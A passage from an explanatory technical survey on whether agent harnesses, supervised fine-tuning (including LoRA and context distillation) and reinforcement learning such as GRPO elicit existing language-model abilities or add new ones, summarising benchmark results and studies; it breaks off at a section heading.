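In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) repeated one of their own measurements, testing three models on 15 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop with each of the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. GPT-4o's score varied most, from 0.400 with one harness to 0.667 with another.

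In a second run with the same harness, tasks and settings, including a temperature of zero, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.867, up from 0.733. It succeeded on two tasks it had previously failed, and its results on the other 13 were unchanged. This difference between identical runs was half as large as the largest harness effect.

With 15 tasks, each one counts for 6.7 points. Even with 50 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 7 points. Using the same tasks for both harnesses reduces but doesn't remove the noise in the comparison. The gap between the best and worst of several harnesses is also biased upward, since it can't be negative and is usually above zero even when the harnesses are equally good.

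Some patterns in these small tests are still informative. ReAct was the worst of the four harnesses for all three models in the customer-service test. Most of the differences in the table from Ursekar and colleagues are many times their standard errors, which come from three rounds of testing. Harness effects of 20 points or more exist, but a difference below about 10 points in a single run of a test this size is very weak evidence of a real effect.

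### Do stronger models need less help?

A harness can do work that a weak model would get wrong and a strong model would get right anyway. Another test by Zhang and colleagues is an extreme case. An agent had to download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. With a harness that did all this automatically and retried failed downloads, all seven models submitted identical, perfect data. When the models had to do this work themselves, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 and two smaller Claude models were still perfect on the task with duplicates, but GPT-4o's score fell to 0.4 and Llama-3.3-70B's to zero.

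If most harness gains were like this, they would disappear as models improved. Hu and colleagues find some support for that in public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A harness listed as "Tools" beat mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 5.6 with Claude 4 Opus. But stronger models also leave fewer failures for a better harness to fix. Mini-SWE-agent failed on 47.2% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32.4% with Claude 4 Opus. The share of those failures that "Tools" recovered fell only a little, from 22% to 17%. For a second harness, OpenHands, it fell more clearly, from 29% to 16%.

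Hu and colleagues compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug fixes. Across successive Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage narrowed from about 6 percentage points (18 tasks) to 2.7 (8 tasks). Across DeepSeek models, it rose and then fell. The oldest model, R1, gained little, V3 and V3.1 gained more, and V4-Pro scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that very weak models can't use a complex harness and very strong ones don't need it. R1 does seem to have made little use of OpenCode, with only about 8 tool calls per task compared with 35 for V3.

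In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) used a program to search for better harnesses for three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The best harness it found raised Qwen3.6-35B from 34.8% to 42.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 52.8% to 62.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 70.8%, and none of ten new harnesses did better. Miyai and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less scaffolding.

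This is weak evidence for a trend. The middle model gained most, and the search covered only ten candidates per model. The program also chose the winning harness on the same 89 tasks used for its final score, with one attempt at each, so luck probably inflates the two gains. For DeepSeek, the other nine candidates scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. The search may have been making a good harness worse, but a better one could still exist.

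Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but found this only on the easier questions. The table shows the gap, in points, between each model's best and worst harness.

| Model | Level 1, crashed runs left out | Level 2, crashed runs left out | Level 2, crashes count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
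| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The gap falls steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest on Level 1, but not on Level 2, however the crashes are treated. The results don't show that stronger models depend more on the harness either, because GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had the smallest gap of the five on Level 2.

Hu and colleagues found a similar split between kinds of task. On ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended tasks based on existing software projects, OpenCode helped only the newer models and gave the weaker ones no consistent advantage. Fixing a bug usually means changing a few functions in a few files, and developers have trained recent models heavily on such tasks. Writing a whole program requires far more exploration and checking, and a model must be capable enough to use a harness that supports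 this.

Current evidence suggests that as models get stronger, harness gains shrink on tasks the stronger model can nearly manage with a simple loop, but continue or even grow on harder ones. Starace's two levels and Hu and colleagues' three benchmarks both fit this pattern, though the samples are small and Starace's tools were unequal. A model could therefore stop needing a harness for this year's tasks and still need a good one for the tasks people try next.

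The gain also depends on the starting harness, so a large reported gain can simply mean that the original harness was poor. Ursekar and colleagues had language models improve three different harnesses for GAIA. The improvements closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when the starting harness didn't work at all, 16% when it was OpenCode, which scored 47.5%, and 2% when it was a research agent that scored 59.6%.

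### Letting a program rewrite the harness

These searches automate what engineers used to do by hand. The prompt rewriter GEPA changes only the wording of instructions, but a program can also rewrite the harness's code. A widely used method is Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It works in a loop:

1. The program runs one or more starting harnesses on a set of validation tasks and saves the scores and the full record of each run.
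2. A coding agent called the proposer reads the earlier harnesses, their scores and whichever records it chooses, works out what went wrong, and writes a new harness.
3. The program runs the new harness on the validation tasks and saves its code, scores and records for the next round.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the harness with the highest validation score.

The proposer is usually a stronger model than the one inside the harness, so some of the improvement may come from the proposer's knowledge, passed on as code and instructions.

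Running the candidates is expensive. With K candidates, N validation tasks and r attempts at each task, the search needs K × N × r runs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, testing ten candidates on 89 tasks, with one attempt each, took 890 runs, 22 hours and $117. Miyai and colleagues cut the cost to $30 by testing each candidate on a fifth of the tasks. Their program gives more weight to tasks that some earlier harnesses solved and others failed. If a share p of past attempts at a task succeeded, its selection weight is roughly p(1 − p), which is highest when half succeeded and zero when all or none did. Small bonuses give unsolved and rarely tested tasks some chance of selection, and a statistical correction makes scores from different samples comparable. The resulting harness scored 61.8%, solving about one task fewer than the harness found by the full search.

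Some of the discoveries are mundane. The stock harness for Luna waited a fixed time after every command, which used up a quarter to a third of the time budget, and about a fifth of the runs ended in a timeout. The new harness moves on as soon as each command finishes, which lets the model complete work it could already do.

In one of the runs by Ursekar and colleagues, the proposer, Claude Opus 5, had the harness make three separate attempts at each OfficeQA question and merge the answers. It later raised the number to four, five and then six. Each attempt with the new harness therefore contains several attempts with the old one and costs several times as much. Part of the gain in pass@1 comes from questions that the old harness could already answer correctly in at least one of several attempts.

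Automatically written harnesses often fit their test conditions too closely. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness scored lower on new tasks than the best validation score from the search. When Ursekar and colleagues ran the finished harnesses with a different model, every harness lost part of its gain on three of the four sets of tasks. The fourth set was GAIA, where the starting harness didn't work with any model.

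### More reliable, or able to do more?

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness to test whether such gains are elicitation or expansion. Claude Opus 5 wrote up to 40 candidate harnesses per search. The researchers then ran the old harness and the selected one 64 or 128 times on each test task. They compared both with a stronger system, which used the old harness with either a larger model or more reasoning.

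Three sets of tasks were static, meaning the harness could only choose what to put in the prompt. The model had to name a disease from its symptoms, the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench), or the ingredients for making a molecule (USPTO). The model was GPT-OSS-20B, and the stronger system used GPT-OSS-120B.

| Tasks | pass@1, old | pass@1, new | pass@1, larger model | pass@64, old | pass@64, new | pass@64, larger model |
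|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| USPTO | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

On LawBench, the new harness raised the model's score by 25.14 points with one attempt, enough to beat a model six times its size by 16 points. The larger model had overtaken the smaller one by the eleventh attempt, and with 64 attempts the new harness's gain over the old harness was only 3.00 points.

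Most of this gain is elicitation. With the old harness, the model solved 53 of the 100 legal cases at least once in 64 attempts per case. With the new one, it solved 49 of those 53, and its higher success rate on these 49 accounts for 21.02 of the 25.14 points gained. It also solved 7 cases that it had never solved with the old harness. These contribute 4.64 points, so the model now solves them about two-thirds of the time on average. Its success rate on each of them with the old harness was probably below 5%, since all 64 attempts failed, so this is a real expansion on a few cases. There was also a real loss on the other 4 cases, which the model had solved about 13% of the time with the old harness and never solved with the new one.

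USPTO also has 7 newly solved tasks, but they add only 0.19 points in total. That averages fewer than two successes in 64 attempts per task, which chance could easily produce. Coverage on USPTO rose from 28% to 32%, a larger increase than on LawBench, but the evidence of expansion is weaker.

Kim and colleagues ran these tests at temperature zero, so the attempts differed mainly because the harness showed the model different examples or rebuilt its stored notes each time. When they prepared the notes once and reused them, the new harness's coverage on LawBench was 53%, no better than the old one's.

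With the selected harness, pass@64 also fell by 6 to 11 points on three new datasets containing other kinds of text. The harness chose a prompt template based on the number and length of the labels in its examples. The template for long lists of short labels allowed several answers, which suits legal cases with several charges. But the same rule picked that template for Banking77, one of the three datasets, where each customer message has exactly one correct label. For "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the model gave two labels, one of them right, and got no credit.

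### When the harness can fetch new evidence

Kim and colleagues also tested two dynamic tasks, in which the harness affects what information the model gets. One of them, HotpotQA, has questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The old harness searches once, has the model write a second query, searches again and answers. One question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*, and the necessary facts are in the article on George Litto. The second query only restated the question. The old harness never found that article in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the text did not mention the producer.

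The new harness searched for the name it had just found. It reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122. For this question the change is clearly expansion, like the second search for the subsidiary's name in the haulage company's system. The model, Qwen3-8B, could already pick out the answer from the article, but the old harness never showed it the article.

Across all 300 questions, the smaller model with the selected new harnesses did better at one attempt than Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, with the old harness. The new harnesses helped much less on the 41 hard questions. Coverage of these at 128 attempts was 29 questions (70.7%) with the old harness, 29 to 30 (70.7% to 73.2%) with the new ones, and 32 (78.0%) with the larger model.

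These numbers are too small to settle much, but further tests supported the same conclusion. None of the 40 candidates from one search beat the larger model on the hard questions at any number of attempts. When Kim and colleagues gave hard questions more weight in the search, pass@1 on them rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. Allowing up to 12 searches per question instead of 2 didn't raise overall coverage either.

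Kim and colleagues scored these answers more leniently than usual. The usual method accepts only an exact match, so "The player is a right-back for Liverpool" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "right-back". Under that rule, the larger Qwen model scored lower than the smaller one. In other studies that require an exact match, a harness could therefore raise scores a lot just by making a model's answers shorter, without making them more accurate.

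The second dynamic test, AppWorld, has an agent write code to operate simulated apps. Here the new harnesses expanded coverage more clearly. On 63 hard tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 52 at least once in 128 attempts with the old harness and between 56 and 58 with the new ones. But the model also solved 58 with the old harness when it reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning expanded coverage as much as the best new harness did.

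A harness mostly elicits abilities the model already has when it presents the same information in a better form, reduces wasted time, or combines several attempts. It can expand what the system can do when it obtains evidence or feedback that the old harness didn't, such as the second article or the behaviour of a reference program, provided the model can use it. On the hard HotpotQA questions, a larger model solved more than Qwen3-8B even with the old harness, so Qwen3-8B's weights were probably partly responsible for its failures.

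## What does supervised fine-tuning change that a prompt does not?

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to fit a set of example answers, while prompts, tools and harnesses leave the weights unchanged.

### The objective and one update

Each training example pairs a question x with an answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ. Fine-tuning looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the example answers:

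L(θ) = − Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum runs over every token of every answer. If the model gives "28" a probability of 12.5% in the answer to the Lyon question, that token adds 2.08 to the loss, compared with 0.01 if the probability is 99%.

Each training step uses a few examples, often 8 or 16. The software runs the model on each question followed by its example answer to get the probability the model gives each answer token. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next few examples.

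Tokens to which the model assigns a low probability have the most influence on training. Training raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability. That factor is 0.875 for "28" at the start and 0.01 once the probability of "28" reaches 99%. Because probabilities add up to one, making "28" more likely also makes "25" and the other candidates less likely. The loss weights all tokens equally, whether they carry facts or style. In a 60-token answer, perhaps one token gives the number of days and the others are wording and layout, so the model learns the company's style along with its facts.

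### LoRA: training a small set of added weights

Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 produces a new set of 175 billion weights for every task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added weights.

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. LoRA replaces a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, by

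W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million weights. With r = 4, B and A together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights, or 0.065% as many. Adapting two such matrices in each layer gives a file of about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. After training, a developer can add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

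Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data contained more information than the adapter could store. It also performed poorly when applied only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, even when they score equally well.

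*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) trained a small model on sequences of 64 random tokens, which it could predict only by memorising them. LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. A soft prompt of 190 trained vectors stored 0.19 bits per trained number, or about 7,000 bits in all, while a LoRA adapter of nearly the same size stored about 110,000. The soft prompt result comes from a single run, and the soft prompt may have stored less because soft prompts are hard to train.

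### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

A model may store a fact without being able to use it. The best-known example is the "reversal curse", described by Berglund and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" cannot answer "Who is A's son?". *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared what Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer after fine-tuning on a set of material with what it could infer when the same material was in its prompt.

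One dataset had 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. Given one of these descriptions and four possible names, the model almost always picked the right name when the dataset was in the prompt, but almost always picked a wrong one after fine-tuning on the dataset instead.

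The fine-tuned model's near-zero score was below the 25% expected from random guessing. Other celebrities in the dataset had appeared in both orders, and the model always preferred names it had seen at the end of a sentence, which partly explains the low score. A follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), addressed this bias by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to output every name. The fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts per question.

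Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger test from 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. A model might be given "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", and have to infer that gruds are rony. The prompt included only an eighth of the articles, because the model did worse when given more, but prompting still beat fine-tuning overall, as it had before. This time the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, probably because other statements in the articles supported the same conclusions. When an article gave only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly.

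The prompt's advantage depends on how well the model uses long prompts. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better than the prompt on some tests, including these two-step deductions. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the prompt much less effective.

### Why a stored fact may not work in reverse

Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" raises the probability of the title after the name. The loss has no term for the probability of the name after the title. Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities, but training doesn't force the network's probabilities to follow it, so an update that raises one may leave the other unchanged.

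When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to reverse anything, because both the name and the title are in the text. The attention layers can find the words that match the question and pick up the name next to them, whichever comes first. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that the weights instead work like a table whose entries the model can look up only by their first item.

A model can partly get around this by reasoning. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out what it remembered before answering. It then did about as well on two-step deductions as it did with the whole dataset in the prompt. Reversals improved much less. When asked which person swam with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled more than a dozen people one at a time and compared each one's description with the question. This only requires recalling a description from a name, which is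 the order the model was trained on. It fails if the model never recalls the right name or misremembers a description, so the model remained far more reliable on reversals when the facts were in the prompt.

Even when a question keeps the original order, a model can fail to answer it because of its wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw only statements, while the other also saw the facts as questions, commands and other forms. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy produced the new capitals.

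| Request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Training four times as long on the new facts left the score at 0.0%. Rewriting the failed request to end in "is" raised the score to 94.8%, and changing the model's internal state just before the answer raised it to 96.3%. Fine-tuning had therefore stored the facts in the weights, and in this case a new prompt elicited them.

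Commercial assistants have had a lot of training on differently worded questions, so they should behave more like the second copy. But that training doesn't eliminate the reversal curse, which Gemini also showed.

### Learning a pattern from examples

*Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could learn hidden shortcuts rather than facts. One such shortcut is to skip a long term in an arithmetic expression because it is always multiplied by zero. The study compared fine-tuning seven small models on 1,600 examples per task with putting up to 32 examples in the prompt. Prompting did better in 24 of the 28 comparisons.

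All four exceptions were in arithmetic, and they were large. Yi-6B scored 88.2% on arithmetic after fine-tuning and 48.2% with examples in the prompt. On a task about relations between objects, the same model scored 52.5% after fine-tuning and 98.0% with the prompt.

The fine-tuned models had seen each example only once, in about 200 updates. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, criticise this as too little training. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from an artificial language, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 50 passes. They then tested whether the models gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical strings that were almost correct, and used the best result for each method.

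On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning usually did better than prompting and worked about equally well for all the models. The results of prompting depended heavily on the model and even on which tokens made up the language. On strings from other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the original. Fine-tuning therefore seems better for learning a pattern from many examples, and prompting seems better for drawing new conclusions from a stated fact.

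Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a formula that helps explain the difference. They measure how many bits of uncertainty about an answer a body of material removes, on average, whether the model reads it in a prompt or learns it by fine-tuning:

gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

"Bits stored" is the information that the prompt or the weights hold about this answer. "Prior repair" corrects the model's general expectations, for example by showing that answers are always a number of days. "Decoding loss" is the information that the model fails to use. In the reversal tests, the fine-tuned model appears to have a large decoding loss, because it has stored the fact but can't use it.

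If the prompt holds all the material, no information is lost in storage, so fine-tuning can beat the prompt by at most the prompt's decoding loss. With GPT-2, a small, old model, fine-tuning's advantage implied that this loss was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Chlon and Huang attribute the loss to the model's general expectations, which reading the material had not fully corrected.

### Does fine-tuning only select a style?

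In the LIMA paper (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on just 1,000 examples, after which it followed instructions well. They concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training teaches it which format to use, a claim known as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Lin and colleagues supported it in 2024 with URIAL, a method that made base models follow instructions using only a carefully designed prompt. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens.

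Some later experiments fit this view. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning taught a small model to work out from examples which attribute of a person it should name. The skill carried over to people who weren't in the fine-tuning data, about whom the model had learned no new facts. Jang and colleagues paired every country with the wrong capital in their first stage of training. This still raised later accuracy on "- Capital of X:" from 0% to 63.9%, so much of what the model learned was how to respond to the request.

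Critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute part of the dispute to vague terms and propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, and its length shows how much information the adaptation needed.

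A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following. But a model with only pre-training could need a program of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best scores. After the developers trained the model further, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues read this result as support for a precise version of the hypothesis. The result shows that adaptation can need very little information compared with pre-training, but it doesn't show that the information is mostly style. As plain text, 151 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, so it could hold the haulage company's whole leave handbook.

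The hypothesis is false if it is read as a limit on what fine-tuning can do. Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences, which contain nothing a model could have learned in pre-training, and the adapters memorised them. The adapters stored slightly more when attached to a network with random weights than to a pre-trained one, provided the scale of the random network's outputs could adjust. LIMA's examples mostly needed abilities that the base model already had, so its success with 1,000 of them is weak evidence about training on unfamiliar material.

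### Teaching a model new facts

The haulage company could therefore train its handbook into a model. Even a very small adapter can store a lot of information. Tan and colleagues trained one with 550,000 weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. For 3,200 sequences, that is about 1.2 million bits. When they hid secret numbers in ordinary training examples, fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. A company that shares an adapter may therefore also be sharing its training data.

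Fine-tuning on the handbook expands what the model can answer without it, because the original model could only guess. But pasting the right page into the prompt would also let the model answer, and would make the fact easier to combine with others. The company can also correct a page in seconds when the allowance changes from 28 days to 30, while changing a fact in the weights takes more training. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) considers keeping facts in separate adapters that developers can swap, which would avoid retraining the whole model and risking damage to its other knowledge.

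How the company writes its training documents also matters. Lampinen and colleagues found that when documents stated facts in several ways, splitting the documents into single sentences and training on each separately helped. A likely reason is that if one sentence gives the allowance and the next repeats it, the model can predict the repetition from the first sentence. The loss on the repetition is then close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

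Fine-tuning a model on new facts may also make it hallucinate more, meaning that it confidently states more falsehoods. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites two 2024 studies for the view that this happens. One plausible explanation is that training a model to answer "28" when it has no stored basis for that number teaches it to give definite numbers in general, so it may also give one for a depot that was never in the data.

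### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation tries to make a model behave without a prompt as it did with one. The developer puts the prompt in front of many typical questions and collects the model's replies. Then the developer removes the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the questions and replies alone. If θ is the original weights, θ′ the new ones and c the prompt, the aim is

p(y | x; θ′) ≈ p(y | c, x; θ)

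for the questions x that users will ask. The model then no longer has to read the prompt at every request, which saves tokens and leaves more of the context window free. In exchange, nobody can edit the prompt or check an answer against it, and the new behaviour is dependable only for questions like those in the training set.

Lampinen and colleagues tested a similar method. They gave a language model the facts in a prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. With the added data, the fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrity reversals as a model with the dataset in its prompt, and it often did better on the nonsense articles. All of this information was already implicit in the original data, but the fine-tuned model could use it only when it was stated explicitly in the training data.

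Training a model on the written-out consequences of some facts doesn't help it with other facts. Chaudhry and colleagues taught a model two sets of facts and added written-out consequences for only the first. On the second set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Training the model to reason about what it remembered did help with the second set, even though that training used only the first.

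The replies can also come from a stronger model, and may then contain knowledge or methods that the student lacks. Chaudhry and colleagues used a stronger Gemini model to write the first examples of reasoning for their student. For the nonsense facts, they used only ten questions. They gave Gemini the correct answers and discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong one. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much the stronger model contributed.

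### Can a prompt imitate fine-tuning?

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) presents a proof that, for any fine-tuned model and any error ε above zero, some prompt makes the original model's output probabilities match the fine-tuned model's to within ε. The prompt consists of the fine-tuning examples followed by the new question.

The proof assumes unlimited context and computing power, and access to the fine-tuning data. It also assumes that the right prompt can make the original model carry out any computation. That is true of some purpose-built transformers, but not of the coin-flip networks of Genewein and colleagues, which no prompt could adapt to a blend of two coins. Finally, the proof assumes that the model learns well from examples in its prompt, which is much of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

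Sharma also estimates how many examples the prompt needs. To match the next-token probabilities in m different contexts, with a vocabulary of V tokens and a failure probability of δ, the number grows in proportion to

(mV / ε²) · ln(m / δ)

For a single context, a vocabulary of 50,000, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 15 million examples, leaving out an unknown constant. The examples in this version are samples from the fine-tuned model, so the model would have to be fine-tuned before anyone could write the prompt meant to replace fine-tuning.

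## Does reinforcement learning teach a model anything it could not already do?

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model whatever its example answers contain. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from scores on its own attempts, so it isn't obvious how it could learn to do something it has never done.

### One question, eight attempts

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same question several times, and software scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then compares each attempt with the rest of the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the "advantage" of attempt i, where Rᵢ is its score:

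Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the haulage company's model answers the Lyon question eight times and gives the correct 28 days twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to lower

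− Σ Aᵢ · ln p(yᵢ | x; θ)

where the sum runs over the eight attempts. This is the fine-tuning loss with two changes. The model's own replies replace the example answers, and each reply counts in proportion to its advantage. Tokens in the right attempts become more likely and tokens in the wrong ones less likely. Real systems add safeguards that keep each update small.

If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups.

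The score depends only on the final answer, so GRPO also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* describes a model that answered a geometry problem with "40" and no working, and received full reward.

### Zero probability stays zero

Many versions of reinforcement learning also penalise the model for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the distribution that balances reward and penalty best:

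q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the starting model, q is the ideal trained model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward. If p₀ gives a reply zero probability, so does q, which means q can produce only replies that p₀ could already produce. Training on sampled replies has the same limit, because it can't reward a reply that the model never produces.

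A language model gives every finite reply some probability, so the theorem does not strictly rule anything out. The multiplying factor can also be enormous. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, right replies gain a factor of about 22,000 over wrong ones, which would raise a success rate of one in 10,000 to 69%. With β = 0.001, the factor has more than 400 digits. The practical limit is whether a right reply turns up during training at all. At a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight replies contains a right one.

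The formula also implies that the success rate on every question rises or stays the same, so coverage should never fall. When coverage does fall in experiments, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of attempts or the need to use one set of weights for every question.

### Coverage curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both more and more attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mainly helps a model take fewer attempts to find solutions it could already reach. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at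 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later work responds to it.

Wu and colleagues looked for the same effect question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The table shows how many questions each trained model gained and lost compared with the model it started from.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
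| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion weights | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Two runs of an unchanged model would also differ on some questions, but with about as many gains as losses. Chance could explain the last row, but not 175 losses against 48 gains.

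Training helped mostly on questions that both the trained model and its starting model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL was right 28% of the time with one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved more of the questions (40%, compared with 30% for ProRL).

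Lucky guesses may explain part of the crossing in mathematics. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. The test therefore favours models that give more varied answers, and training made the answers less varied in every model that Wu and colleagues checked. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the earlier ProRL version solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems that luck could explain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers can let bad reasoning through. But losses also outnumbered gains on a set of tasks outside mathematics, including programming, where a wrong method rarely passes by accident.

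*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.) If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so training on them does nothing to preserve that ability. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights.

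More training can make this worse. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-weight model through 300 steps of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On one set of olympiad problems, the number of lost problems rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. Further training does not always reduce coverage. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, fine-tuning kept or raised coverage on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four.

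### Twenty-nine "fixed" problems

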